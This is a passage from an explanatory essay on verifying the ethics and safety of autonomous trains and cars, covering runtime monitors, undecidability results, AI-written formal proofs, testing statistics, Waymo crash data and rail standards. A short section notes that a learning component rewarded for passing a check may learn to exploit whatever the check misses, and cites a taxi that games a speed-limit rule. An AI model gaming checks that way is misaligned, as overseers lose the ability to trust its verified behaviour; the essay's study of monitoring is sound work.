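A monitor needs a fallback that is acceptable whenever it has to step in. Braking is usually acceptable for a car following another, but in the tunnel fire, stopping is the contested choice. If the learner proposed driving out of the tunnel, a monitor that treated stopping as safe would override it and stop, the option with by far the most casualties in Trentesaux and Karnouskos's simulation.

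Changing the fallback to "drive to the exit" would not solve the problem, because another train might be standing there or the fire might have damaged the motors. Engineers could write a fallback that compares the options, but it would need forecasts of the fire and the passengers' movements, as well as a policy for weighing casualties. It would be as complicated as the ethical controller it was supposed to protect, and engineers would have to verify all of it.

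Other vehicles have the same problem. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines. If a drone loses its signal, its fallback is to retrace its path and land, but on the way it could hit the mine's walls or equipment and, in the worst case, start a fire or an explosion. Prebet and colleagues suggest verifying the network itself for uses "without an obvious fallback strategy". This is possible only if the network is small enough and its inputs have a precise description.

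Engineers can sometimes have the monitor act earlier, while a good fallback still exists. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors concentrate on immediate dangers, such as collisions or leaving the road, and proposes also checking whether a command keeps later goals within reach. For a train, such a rule could be:

If a fire alarm is on and the train can still stop before the tunnel, it must not enter.

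A train travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 800 metres to stop, so the rule works if the alarm goes off at least that far from the tunnel. The rule makes the dilemma less frequent, but it does not help if the alarm goes off later or if the only place to stop is a high bridge.

### Ethical rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce an ethical rule if it can check the rule from measurements and at least one acceptable action always satisfies it. One example is a minimum distance for passing cyclists, because the car can wait behind the cyclist. Another is a lower speed limit near schools. These rules still protect people if the learner changes every day, and engineers can prove this without knowing how it has changed. The ethical governor also worked by vetoing forbidden actions.

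Where rules can conflict, engineers can rank them in advance so that the monitor always has an action to permit, as Krasowski and Althoff did with the emergency manoeuvre. The monitor can also record each time it overrules the learner. In their tests, ships trained with the shield needed the emergency manoeuvre in about 6% of time steps, compared with 10% for ships given the shield only after training. If this figure rose suddenly after an update, engineers could tell that the learner had changed for the worse, even if nobody had been hurt.

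A monitor that checks one action at a time will miss wrongdoing that isn't visible in any single action. It would have approved every move of Alcaraz's taxi, which waited until evening so that the speed limit would no longer apply. It would also miss the risk that builds up when thousands of cars pass the same cyclist, unless someone had already divided an acceptable total risk among the cars.

Some ethical duties require a machine to act rather than refrain from acting. A monitor can enforce these too if the action is nearly always harmless. In the factory that Trentesaux and Karnouskos describe, it could raise the alarm whenever someone lay motionless on the floor. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, so engineers could set the sensors to report doubtful cases. They could not do the same for smoke on a train if the monitor responded by stopping the train in a tunnel, because a false alarm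 could leave hundreds of people stuck underground.

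## Is the missing proof a matter of time or of principle?

A monitor could not choose a stopping place in the tunnel fire, because the choice needs forecasts and a policy that someone would also have to verify. The remaining question is whether a full proof of ethical behaviour will come with time or can never exist. Some obstacles come from logic and are permanent, while others come from the cost of expert labour, which AI has begun to cut sharply. The hardest obstacle to remove is the difference between the model in a proof and real roads, people and fires.

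### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never endangers a passenger" is one such property.

The theorem builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually finish. Suppose a checker H could always do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own code. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own code, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

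Now suppose a checker could judge the safety of every train-control program. Take any calculation q and write this program:

run q, then start the train with its doors open

The program is safe exactly if q never finishes. The safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests even numbers one after another and performs a forbidden action only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program had not performed the action after testing every even number up to 2,000,004. But certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

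Some requirements are harder to certify than others. Seeing a program break a prohibition proves the violation, but no amount of watching proves that the program will never break it. For a duty to act eventually, such as answering every request, Pérez-Acle proves that no method can reliably confirm either compliance or violation, because a late answer looks the same as no answer until it arrives. Duties to help, which Trentesaux and Karnouskos call altruism, take this form if they have no deadline. If the duty is to sound the alarm within ten seconds of detecting a fire, an observer can tell within ten seconds whether the program complied in each case.

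Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply the halting problem to ethics with a railway example. An engineer suspected of sabotage has supplied new software for a railway switch. A robot guard that has her code must release her if the software can never send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and keep her in custody if it can. One choice is clearly right and the code determines which, but no program can identify the right choice in every such case. This is true even if she truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly.

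*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) goes further and treats the halting problem as a limit on machine morality itself, because a machine cannot determine in advance whether its search for an answer will end. This is a difficulty for open-ended moral reasoning, but it matters less on a burning train, where every search has a deadline. The train's controller compares three stops, and engineers can make it take a default action if it has not finished within a second. The halting problem then no longer prevents a decision, although people can still disagree about the default.

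### Programs built to be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem does not rule out a verdict on a particular program. The level-crossing model, for example, had six states, and a search through them settled the question. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties, instead of building an arbitrary AI and trying to check it afterwards.

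Melo and colleagues also note that an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and a program could in principle try them all. But five 32-bit sensor readings already give about 10⁴⁸ inputs, too many to try in practice. Verification tools therefore have difficulty with large networks because of the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce, and not because the problem is undecidable.

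For software in general, Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the maker to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though finding one may be impossible. The operator of the railway switch could then refuse any code without a valid proof, instead of having to judge whatever an engineer delivered. Linux already does something similar with small programs that extend its kernel, the core of the operating system. It runs them only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. A railway could easily accept these rejections, since it needs only one controller with a proof.

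Englert and colleagues worry that governments could use the theorem to excuse misconduct by their autonomous weapons as a provably unavoidable exception. The maker of a driverless train could offer the same excuse, but it would be a poor one if the maker could have chosen a design that came with a proof.

The theorem does not establish how often the problem arises in practice. Pérez-Acle tested this on 2.2 million random short programs, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on the length of the program, but running it for 128 steps missed none. But when programs were written to defeat a particular checker, a checker that ran such a program for its whole time limit was always right, and every faster checker in the experiment was wrong.

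A learning component probably falls between these cases. Nobody writes it to defeat the checker, but if training rewards it for passing a check, it may learn to exploit whatever the check misses.

### Undecidability and continued learning

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to self-modifying systems. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. It also criticises Melo and colleagues for relying on finite machines, because a proof about one finite machine does not cover what that machine later becomes.

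The conclusion is too strong for many learning components. One short proof covered every future version of the one-parameter controller because the controller's program restricted what it could learn. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. That may be a serious loss for a general-purpose AI that rewrites its own code, but a brake controller doesn't need to be that general.

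A different argument concerns single decisions. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. The paper shows that no fixed proof system can prove statements of this form once n is large enough:

decision x follows the policy, and the complexity of x is above n

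Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every decision that complies with the policy, but this does not follow. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the second half of the two-part statement in Hasan's argument is unprovable for large n, so the whole statement is unprovable even if the first half is easy to prove. For example, if the policy is that the train never exceeds 80 km/h, a program can check any decision by comparing two numbers, however complex the camera images behind it.

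The paper's practical advice to attach a proof to each decision is sensible even without the theorem. Pek and Althoff's monitor already does something similar when it verifies a fail-safe path before the car starts a manoeuvre.

### The falling cost of proofs

For decades, proofs about software were rare mainly because they took so much expert labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

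In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification is no longer limited to projects that can devote years of expert effort to it.

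Claude proved quite a narrow property. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned such tests into specifications and proved them for every input up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests. Each proof establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a model of a particular type of processor running Linux. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found in the code.

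The seL4 team proved a stronger property, that the kernel does what its specification requires. A library could satisfy the no-crash property and still return wrong answers, so the two projects are not directly comparable. Claude has also proved at least one property of the stronger type. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof that compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard.

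AI can also produce difficult proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes another project, in which researchers used AI models with expert guidance to prove how a compiled program behaves from start to finish on Linux.

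These results support the view that much of the missing proof is a matter of time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits AI particularly well. Language models often make things up, but a proof checker rejects any invalid step and the AI has to try again. People therefore have to trust only the checker, a small program that others have verified.

Boissier and colleagues expected theorem proving for ethical agents to sometimes need human help, and AI can now do much of that work. Railways could benefit from this soon, because signalling logic, runtime monitors and hand-written ethical agents are all ordinary programs.

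A proof like those for the libraries could establish that the program running an object detector never crashes, but not that the detector has learned to identify objects correctly. The proof would still hold if the detector reported every child near the track as a bush.

### Who checks the specification?

In the 1970s, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs would never earn the trust that mathematicians place in a theorem. They reasoned that mathematicians read, discuss and reuse each other's proofs, but nobody would want to read a long, tedious proof about a program. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) returns to this debate now that AI has revived interest in verification. Nobody will read a proof of 180 million lines, and with a reliable proof checker nobody has to. But people still have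 to read the specification and judge whether it states what they want.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The software company Succinct ran into this problem when it used Claude to verify the mathematics behind VEIL, one of its systems. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake in the part that people had to take on trust, which made one theorem weaker than the company's paper claimed. Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The team found most such issues only after building a tool for reviewing the formal statements.

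Keles (2026) is optimistic about verification in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Succinct's team could at least compare the formal statements with a mathematical paper, but an ethical policy for a burning train has no such reference text. People can approve every line of a policy and miss what follows from it, as with the smart home that would not evacuate. AI could help by working out thousands of consequences for people to review, but the people affected would still have to say which are acceptable.

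### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers believe that proofs can cover a machine's effects on the world as well as its code. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should rely on powerful AI only when it comes with proofs that it meets their requirements. The AI could find the proofs itself, since people only need to check them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a framework with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof.

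The world model can include uncertainty, so the result may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never happen. This makes the proposal more realistic than a demand for certainty. It also makes it possible to calculate how much depends on the model:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(model is wrong)

Suppose a verifier proves that, if the model is right, a train journey has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the overall limit on the chance of harm is also about one in a thousand. A better proof that reduced the first figure to one in a billion would hardly change that limit. The chance that the model is wrong has to be estimated by observing the world, because a proof based on a model can't show whether the model is right.

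Supporters have a good answer, which is to make the model cautious. It can assume a minimum level of braking that the train will almost certainly achieve, rather than predict exactly how the train brakes. The weaker the assumption, the less likely it is to be wrong. Feng and colleagues' monitor used a cautious assumption about the slope of the track. Caution usually reduces performance, since a car has to drive more slowly if its model assumes a wet road.

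Researchers have already tested parts of this approach on the road, in a BMW 7 Series. Their online verification had all three components: a model of other road users' legal movements, a ban on causing collisions, and a program that checked each path. Modelling those movements is a much smaller task than modelling everything a vehicle might affect.

### The case for testing whole systems

Sceptics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for a machine that works among people. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, give the example of a robot that parks cars. Customers could reasonably ask whether it would notice a child left in the car or a dog underneath it, and what it would do then. Engineers can add both cases to a model once somebody has thought of them, but Harel and colleagues want assurance about dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. Leahy and colleagues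 go further, arguing that unknown aspects of the environment are inherently impossible to model. They add that autonomous systems often maintain their own model of their surroundings, and that it is unclear how to verify that this model is correct.

Andrew Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models of people and the physical world detailed enough to support the strongest guarantees.

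*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) concludes that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole system. Vehicles constantly join and leave traffic, and engineers lack a suitable mathematical framework for describing such changing groups. Sifakis and Harel do not reject models or proofs, and they recommend combining learned components, such as those that interpret camera images, with decision-making based on explicit models. They acknowledge that testing also needs better theory and clearer criteria for success.

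Supporters of proof can reply that a simulation needs a world model too. If Trentesaux and Karnouskos's digital twin leaves out smoke, every fire simulated with it will leave out smoke as well. Since a simulation covers only a sample of the cases in its model, a proof is stronger when both are feasible. Harel and colleagues themselves describe existing simulators as constrained and synthetic. Only real-world tests avoid relying on a world model, and nobody can stage a fire on a train full of passengers to test where it should stop.

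The reply is convincing against simulation, but it leaves the model as uncertain as before. Choosing a cautious model does not always help either, because it works best when one action is clearly safer than the others. Braking early is safer for a car that might be on a wet road. In the tunnel fire, every option can go wrong. Suppose engineers allow for a fire that spreads faster than expected and for motors that fail on the way out, and get these ranges:

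| Where the train stops | Fewest deaths | Most deaths |
|---|---|---|
| At once, inside the tunnel | 20 | 50 |
| At the end of the tunnel | 3 | 60 |

The ranges overlap, so no verifier can prove that driving out saves lives. A verifier could prove that stopping at once leads to fewer deaths in the worst case, so a controller designed to minimise worst-case deaths would stop in the tunnel. If motors rarely fail, this is probably the wrong decision. A controller designed to minimise the expected number of deaths would need the probability of each outcome. To estimate these probabilities, engineers need fire experiments, evacuation drills and records of how often motors fail in burning trains.

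## How much can testing and service experience show instead?

Drills, experiments and service records do not depend on a world model, but they need many observations. A few weeks of driving can reveal a common fault, but engineers must observe the system for a very long time to show that a fault is very rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n trials without a failure. If each trial has a chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is:

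(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Engineers often ask for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. They have it once a system that failed at rate p would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this happens when np is about 3:

n ≈ 3/p

| Claim | Record needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| At least 99% of cases handled correctly | 299 cases |
| Fewer road deaths per mile than the US average in 2025 | 273 million miles |
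| Less than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |
| Less than one failure in a trillion hours | 3 trillion hours (342 million years) |

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as the usual limit for civil airliners, and one in a trillion for a safety-critical processor on urban trains. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the airliner limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the time needed, but 1,000 vehicles would still have to run for 342 years each to show that they met the airliner limit.

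The figure for road deaths goes back to *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated 275 million miles from the US death rate at the time. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives 273 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance to 303 million miles. If one death occurred during the test, the fleet would need about 431 million miles to support the same claim against the 2025 rate.

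### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined whether anyone could avoid these long tests. They started with a system that may fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

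Developers can try to extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

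Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers go wrong on the same ones. Object detectors trained on similar photographs probably miss the same objects for the same reason.

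A reasonable amount of testing also cannot establish that the versions are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures are 1,000 times as common as they would be if the versions were independent, yet engineers would probably not see one in 100 years of testing.

### What prior evidence can add

These calculations ignore everything engineers know about a system apart from its test record. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. In a simple case of the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, the chance of no failure in the next t hours is:

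(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours the system has run without failing, and b is the value of the earlier evidence, expressed as additional failure-free hours. With no earlier evidence, b is zero, and a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000.

Prior evidence can therefore shorten a test, but it must make up for every hour removed. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, b and t₀ must add up to a billion hours. If engineers test for 1,000 hours, the prior evidence must be worth the other 999,999,000, and the test adds almost nothing to what they already believed.

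A good record with earlier products is limited evidence that a new one will succeed. If a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the next system has an 11/12 chance of succeeding, or about 92%. New products also differ from old ones in ways that nobody knows how to measure.

A proof can support stronger claims than testing can. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recommend considering the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it has no faults. If engineers are 99% sure that a small braking monitor is perfect, the chance that its software will ever fail is at most 1%, however long it runs. No feasible test could support such a claim by itself. But this reasoning helps only with programs that might be perfect, which rules out an object detector that has already made mistakes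 in ordinary tests.

### 271 million driverless miles

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a large fleet can collect useful evidence about them. The largest published record comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the fleet's crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance:

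| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes with an injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| – with another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| – one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| – with a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| – with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 |

Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it. In an independent study of Waymo's earlier driving, its cars ran into the vehicle ahead in two crashes, and other vehicles ran into them in 13.

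The estimate for human drivers starts from police records in the same counties. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the count of human injury crashes upward, because drivers don't report about 32% of them to the police. Waymo's own crash count comes from reports that federal rules require, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

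*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method. The researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%.

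The two comparisons use very different figures for human drivers. Waymo estimates 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues found 1.49. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is only 55% below the lower figure, but it includes minor injuries that most people would never report. When Teoh and colleagues left such cases out, Waymo's rate fell to 0.28. Both comparisons therefore show a reduction of just over 80%, so the result probably doesn't depend on how either group adjusted its data.

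### Objections to the comparison

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. Injury crashes are harder to overlook, and Waymo had 76% fewer of them in San Francisco, which supports that explanation. In Austin, Waymo had 3% more crashes than human drivers, but the sample was very small.

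A more serious objection is that about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody on board, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This explains part of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it. Airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too, and the number of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. Insurance data show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo collaborated on that study, so it is not fully independent.

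Critics also argue that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe". The comparison instead tests whether replacing ordinary drivers with these cars reduces injuries, and there is strong evidence that it does in the cities studied.

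The result applies only to Waymo's cars on the streets where they drive, which get hardly any snow. Other driverless systems can be far worse. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the driving program Autoware in simulation and on a test track. The program crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

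### Deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly the distance that the rule of three requires, but the rule applies only if there have been no deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and states that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

In the cities Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, average drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the study's 50 million miles. Waymo's cars were in none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had roughly a 33% chance of the same result.

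Over 271 million miles, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's fleet had three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. If none or one was fatal, the fleet's fatal crash rate is probably lower than the human rate, because average drivers would have so few fatal crashes only about 2% of the time. If two or three were fatal, chance could reasonably explain the difference. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but it is indirect evidence.

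### Why dilemmas are harder to test than crashes

Nobody knows how often a car faces a real dilemma. Suppose it happens once in 10 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car handles at least 99% of dilemmas correctly, engineers would need 299 dilemmas without a mistake, which would take about 3 billion miles. If the car made one mistake, they would need 473 dilemmas and about 4.7 billion miles.

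Waymo's whole fleet would have encountered about 27 dilemmas so far. If it had handled all of them correctly, engineers could conclude only that it handles at least 89% of dilemmas correctly.

They would also have to recognise the 27 cases and judge them. A crash leaves damage and usually a report, but a wrong choice between two harms may look like an ordinary accident. If a burning train stops at the end of a tunnel and six people die, the records do not show whether 27 would have died if it had stopped immediately. Investigators would have to simulate the alternative and use an agreed policy to judge which outcome was better. Crash statistics do not provide that policy.

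A fleet's average can also hide who bears the risk, as a detector's average accuracy can. Over the distance Waymo has driven, human drivers would be expected to have 93 crashes that injure pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, only about one of those crashes would injure a wheelchair user, so the fleet's record would show little about whether it avoids wheelchair users better than human drivers do.

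Some ethical behaviour occurs often enough to test on the road. If a car overtakes a cyclist every ten miles, it will do so 299 times in about 3,000 miles, and its sensors can measure the gap each time. A fleet operator could check within days whether its cars leave cyclists enough room, and whether they leave less in poorer districts. Service experience is therefore good evidence of how a car distributes everyday risks, once someone has decided how much room is enough.

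### Simulated dilemmas

Simulation can produce rare events on demand. Butler and Finelli noted that a program that rarely makes decisions is much easier to test than one that runs constantly. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their requirement. If a program made only one decision a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. Choosing where to stop the burning train is a similarly rare decision. At the same speed, a computer could run 299 simulated fires in half a minute.

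Butler and Finelli add that someone must check whether each answer is right. This is easy if the policy is to minimise casualties and the simulator counts them, but the test then shows only whether the controller follows that policy. If a panel of people judges the answers instead, its mistakes limit what the test can show. A panel that wrongly approved one answer in 50 could not show that the controller was right 99% of the time.

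The simulated cases must also occur in realistic proportions. Suppose a train's controller chooses badly whenever the train is overcrowded. If one real fire in ten involves an overcrowded train, the controller will choose badly in 10% of real fires. But if only one simulated fire in 1,000 involves an overcrowded train, the controller has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests.

For ordinary traffic, engineers can estimate the proportions from recorded driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) argues that testers need an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate as well as a fixed list of test scenarios. Testers can get such an estimate quickly by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and correcting for it afterwards. If simulated cars cut in 1,000 times as often as cars on real roads, each crash that follows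 from a cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction works only if engineers know how often drivers really cut in. Engineers have no comparable records for fires on driverless trains.

The simulator must also resemble the world. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the fleet's mileage can't yet provide. But its value depends on how accurately Waymo reconstructed the crashes, and on how the other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

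Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then became whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging the answers, a doubt that more tests do not reduce.

### What an update does to the record

A clean safety record is evidence about the software that produced it. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few for a reliable comparison. That is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on injuries to date, but it doesn't separately measure the safety of the latest version, which is the one passengers ride with today.

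Suppose each version of Waymo's software drives 20 million miles before the next replaces it. At the rates Waymo publishes, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 13, which could be enough to show that a single version has fewer than human drivers. But human drivers would average only about 0.4 fatal crashes, so even a version with none would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

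A correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how serious that fault might be. Suppose the old version caused one death per 100 million miles, and there is a 1% chance that the update raised this to 100. The expected rate is then:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 2

A 1% chance that the update introduced the fault doubles the expected number of deaths, however good the old version's record was. Driving the new version can remove most of this doubt quite quickly, because a fleet with the fault would have only a 5% chance of covering 3 million miles without a death. A fault that only doubled the death rate would be much harder to find, because the fleet would still have a 14% chance of covering 100 million miles without a death.

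Waymo replies that its record also supports the process by which it approves new versions. The evidence gives this some support. Teoh and colleagues note that studies of the company's cars in 2017 and 2024 found 64% and 55% fewer crashes than for human drivers, so the advantage has lasted through years of changes. But this argument is like the one based on a company's ten successful systems. If 50 updates in a row had turned out well, the estimated chance of the next one turning out well would be 51/52, or about 98%. The estimate also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, which a completely redesigned driving model would not.

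If a system keeps learning in service, there may be no stable version to test. If each of 3,000 cars adapted to its own streets, a record of 300 million miles would consist of 3,000 separate records averaging 100,000 miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers average about 270,000 miles per injury crash, so most of the cars would have no injury crashes on record even if they were no safer than an ordinary driver.

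## What do regulators and standards accept in place of a proof?

Engineers cannot verify learning components completely or test them for long enough to rule out rare faults, but regulators still have to decide whether to approve them. None of the main rules for trains, aircraft or cars requires a formal proof that such a component is safe, let alone ethical. Regulators accept other evidence and generally expect training to stop before approval. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but companies often follow them anyway because doing so helps to convince the approval authority.

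### Rail

EN 50716 is the current European standard for railway software. Projects could use its predecessor, EN 50128, until 30 October 2026, according to the Austrian edition, OVE's *Bahnanwendungen* (2024). Genorma's *EN 50716:2023* (2023) lists the standard as harmonised under the EU's rail interoperability directive, so authorities presume that software which follows the standard meets the parts of the directive that the standard covers.

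Railway engineers grade each software function by how dangerous its failure would be, from "basic integrity" up to safety integrity level 4. EN 50128 highly recommended formal methods at levels 3 and 4, and EN 50716 keeps them. A project can leave them out if it uses an approved combination of other techniques, such as testing and automatic code analysis.

By contrast, EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at levels 1 to 4 and makes no recommendation for basic integrity. A project can still use them if it justifies the decision in writing. But if Germany's driverless trains relied on the learned object detector to brake for people on the track, the developers would have to justify this to an independent assessor, even though there is no accepted method of verifying the detector. They could avoid the problem by giving the safety function to a conventional monitor. A detector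 that kept learning in service would be even harder to justify, since EN 50128 also advised against software that reconfigures itself while running.

The European standards body CENELEC is preparing an amendment on AI. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) describes it as a clarification that leaves the technical requirements unchanged, because standards for verifying AI on railways are still at an early stage. The amendment will explain that the advice against AI does not strictly apply to support tools, which would presumably include an AI that helps engineers write proofs. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026) lists April 2027 as the planned publication date.

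Some railway rules indirectly rank one harm against another, although the software standards do not. The EU's technical rules for trains require a passenger train with a fire on board to be able to continue to a suitable place for firefighting. They also let the driver override a passenger's emergency alarm so that the train need not stop in a tunnel. Engineers can check whether the brakes would still allow the train to keep moving, but not the decision to continue, because the rules leave that to the driver.

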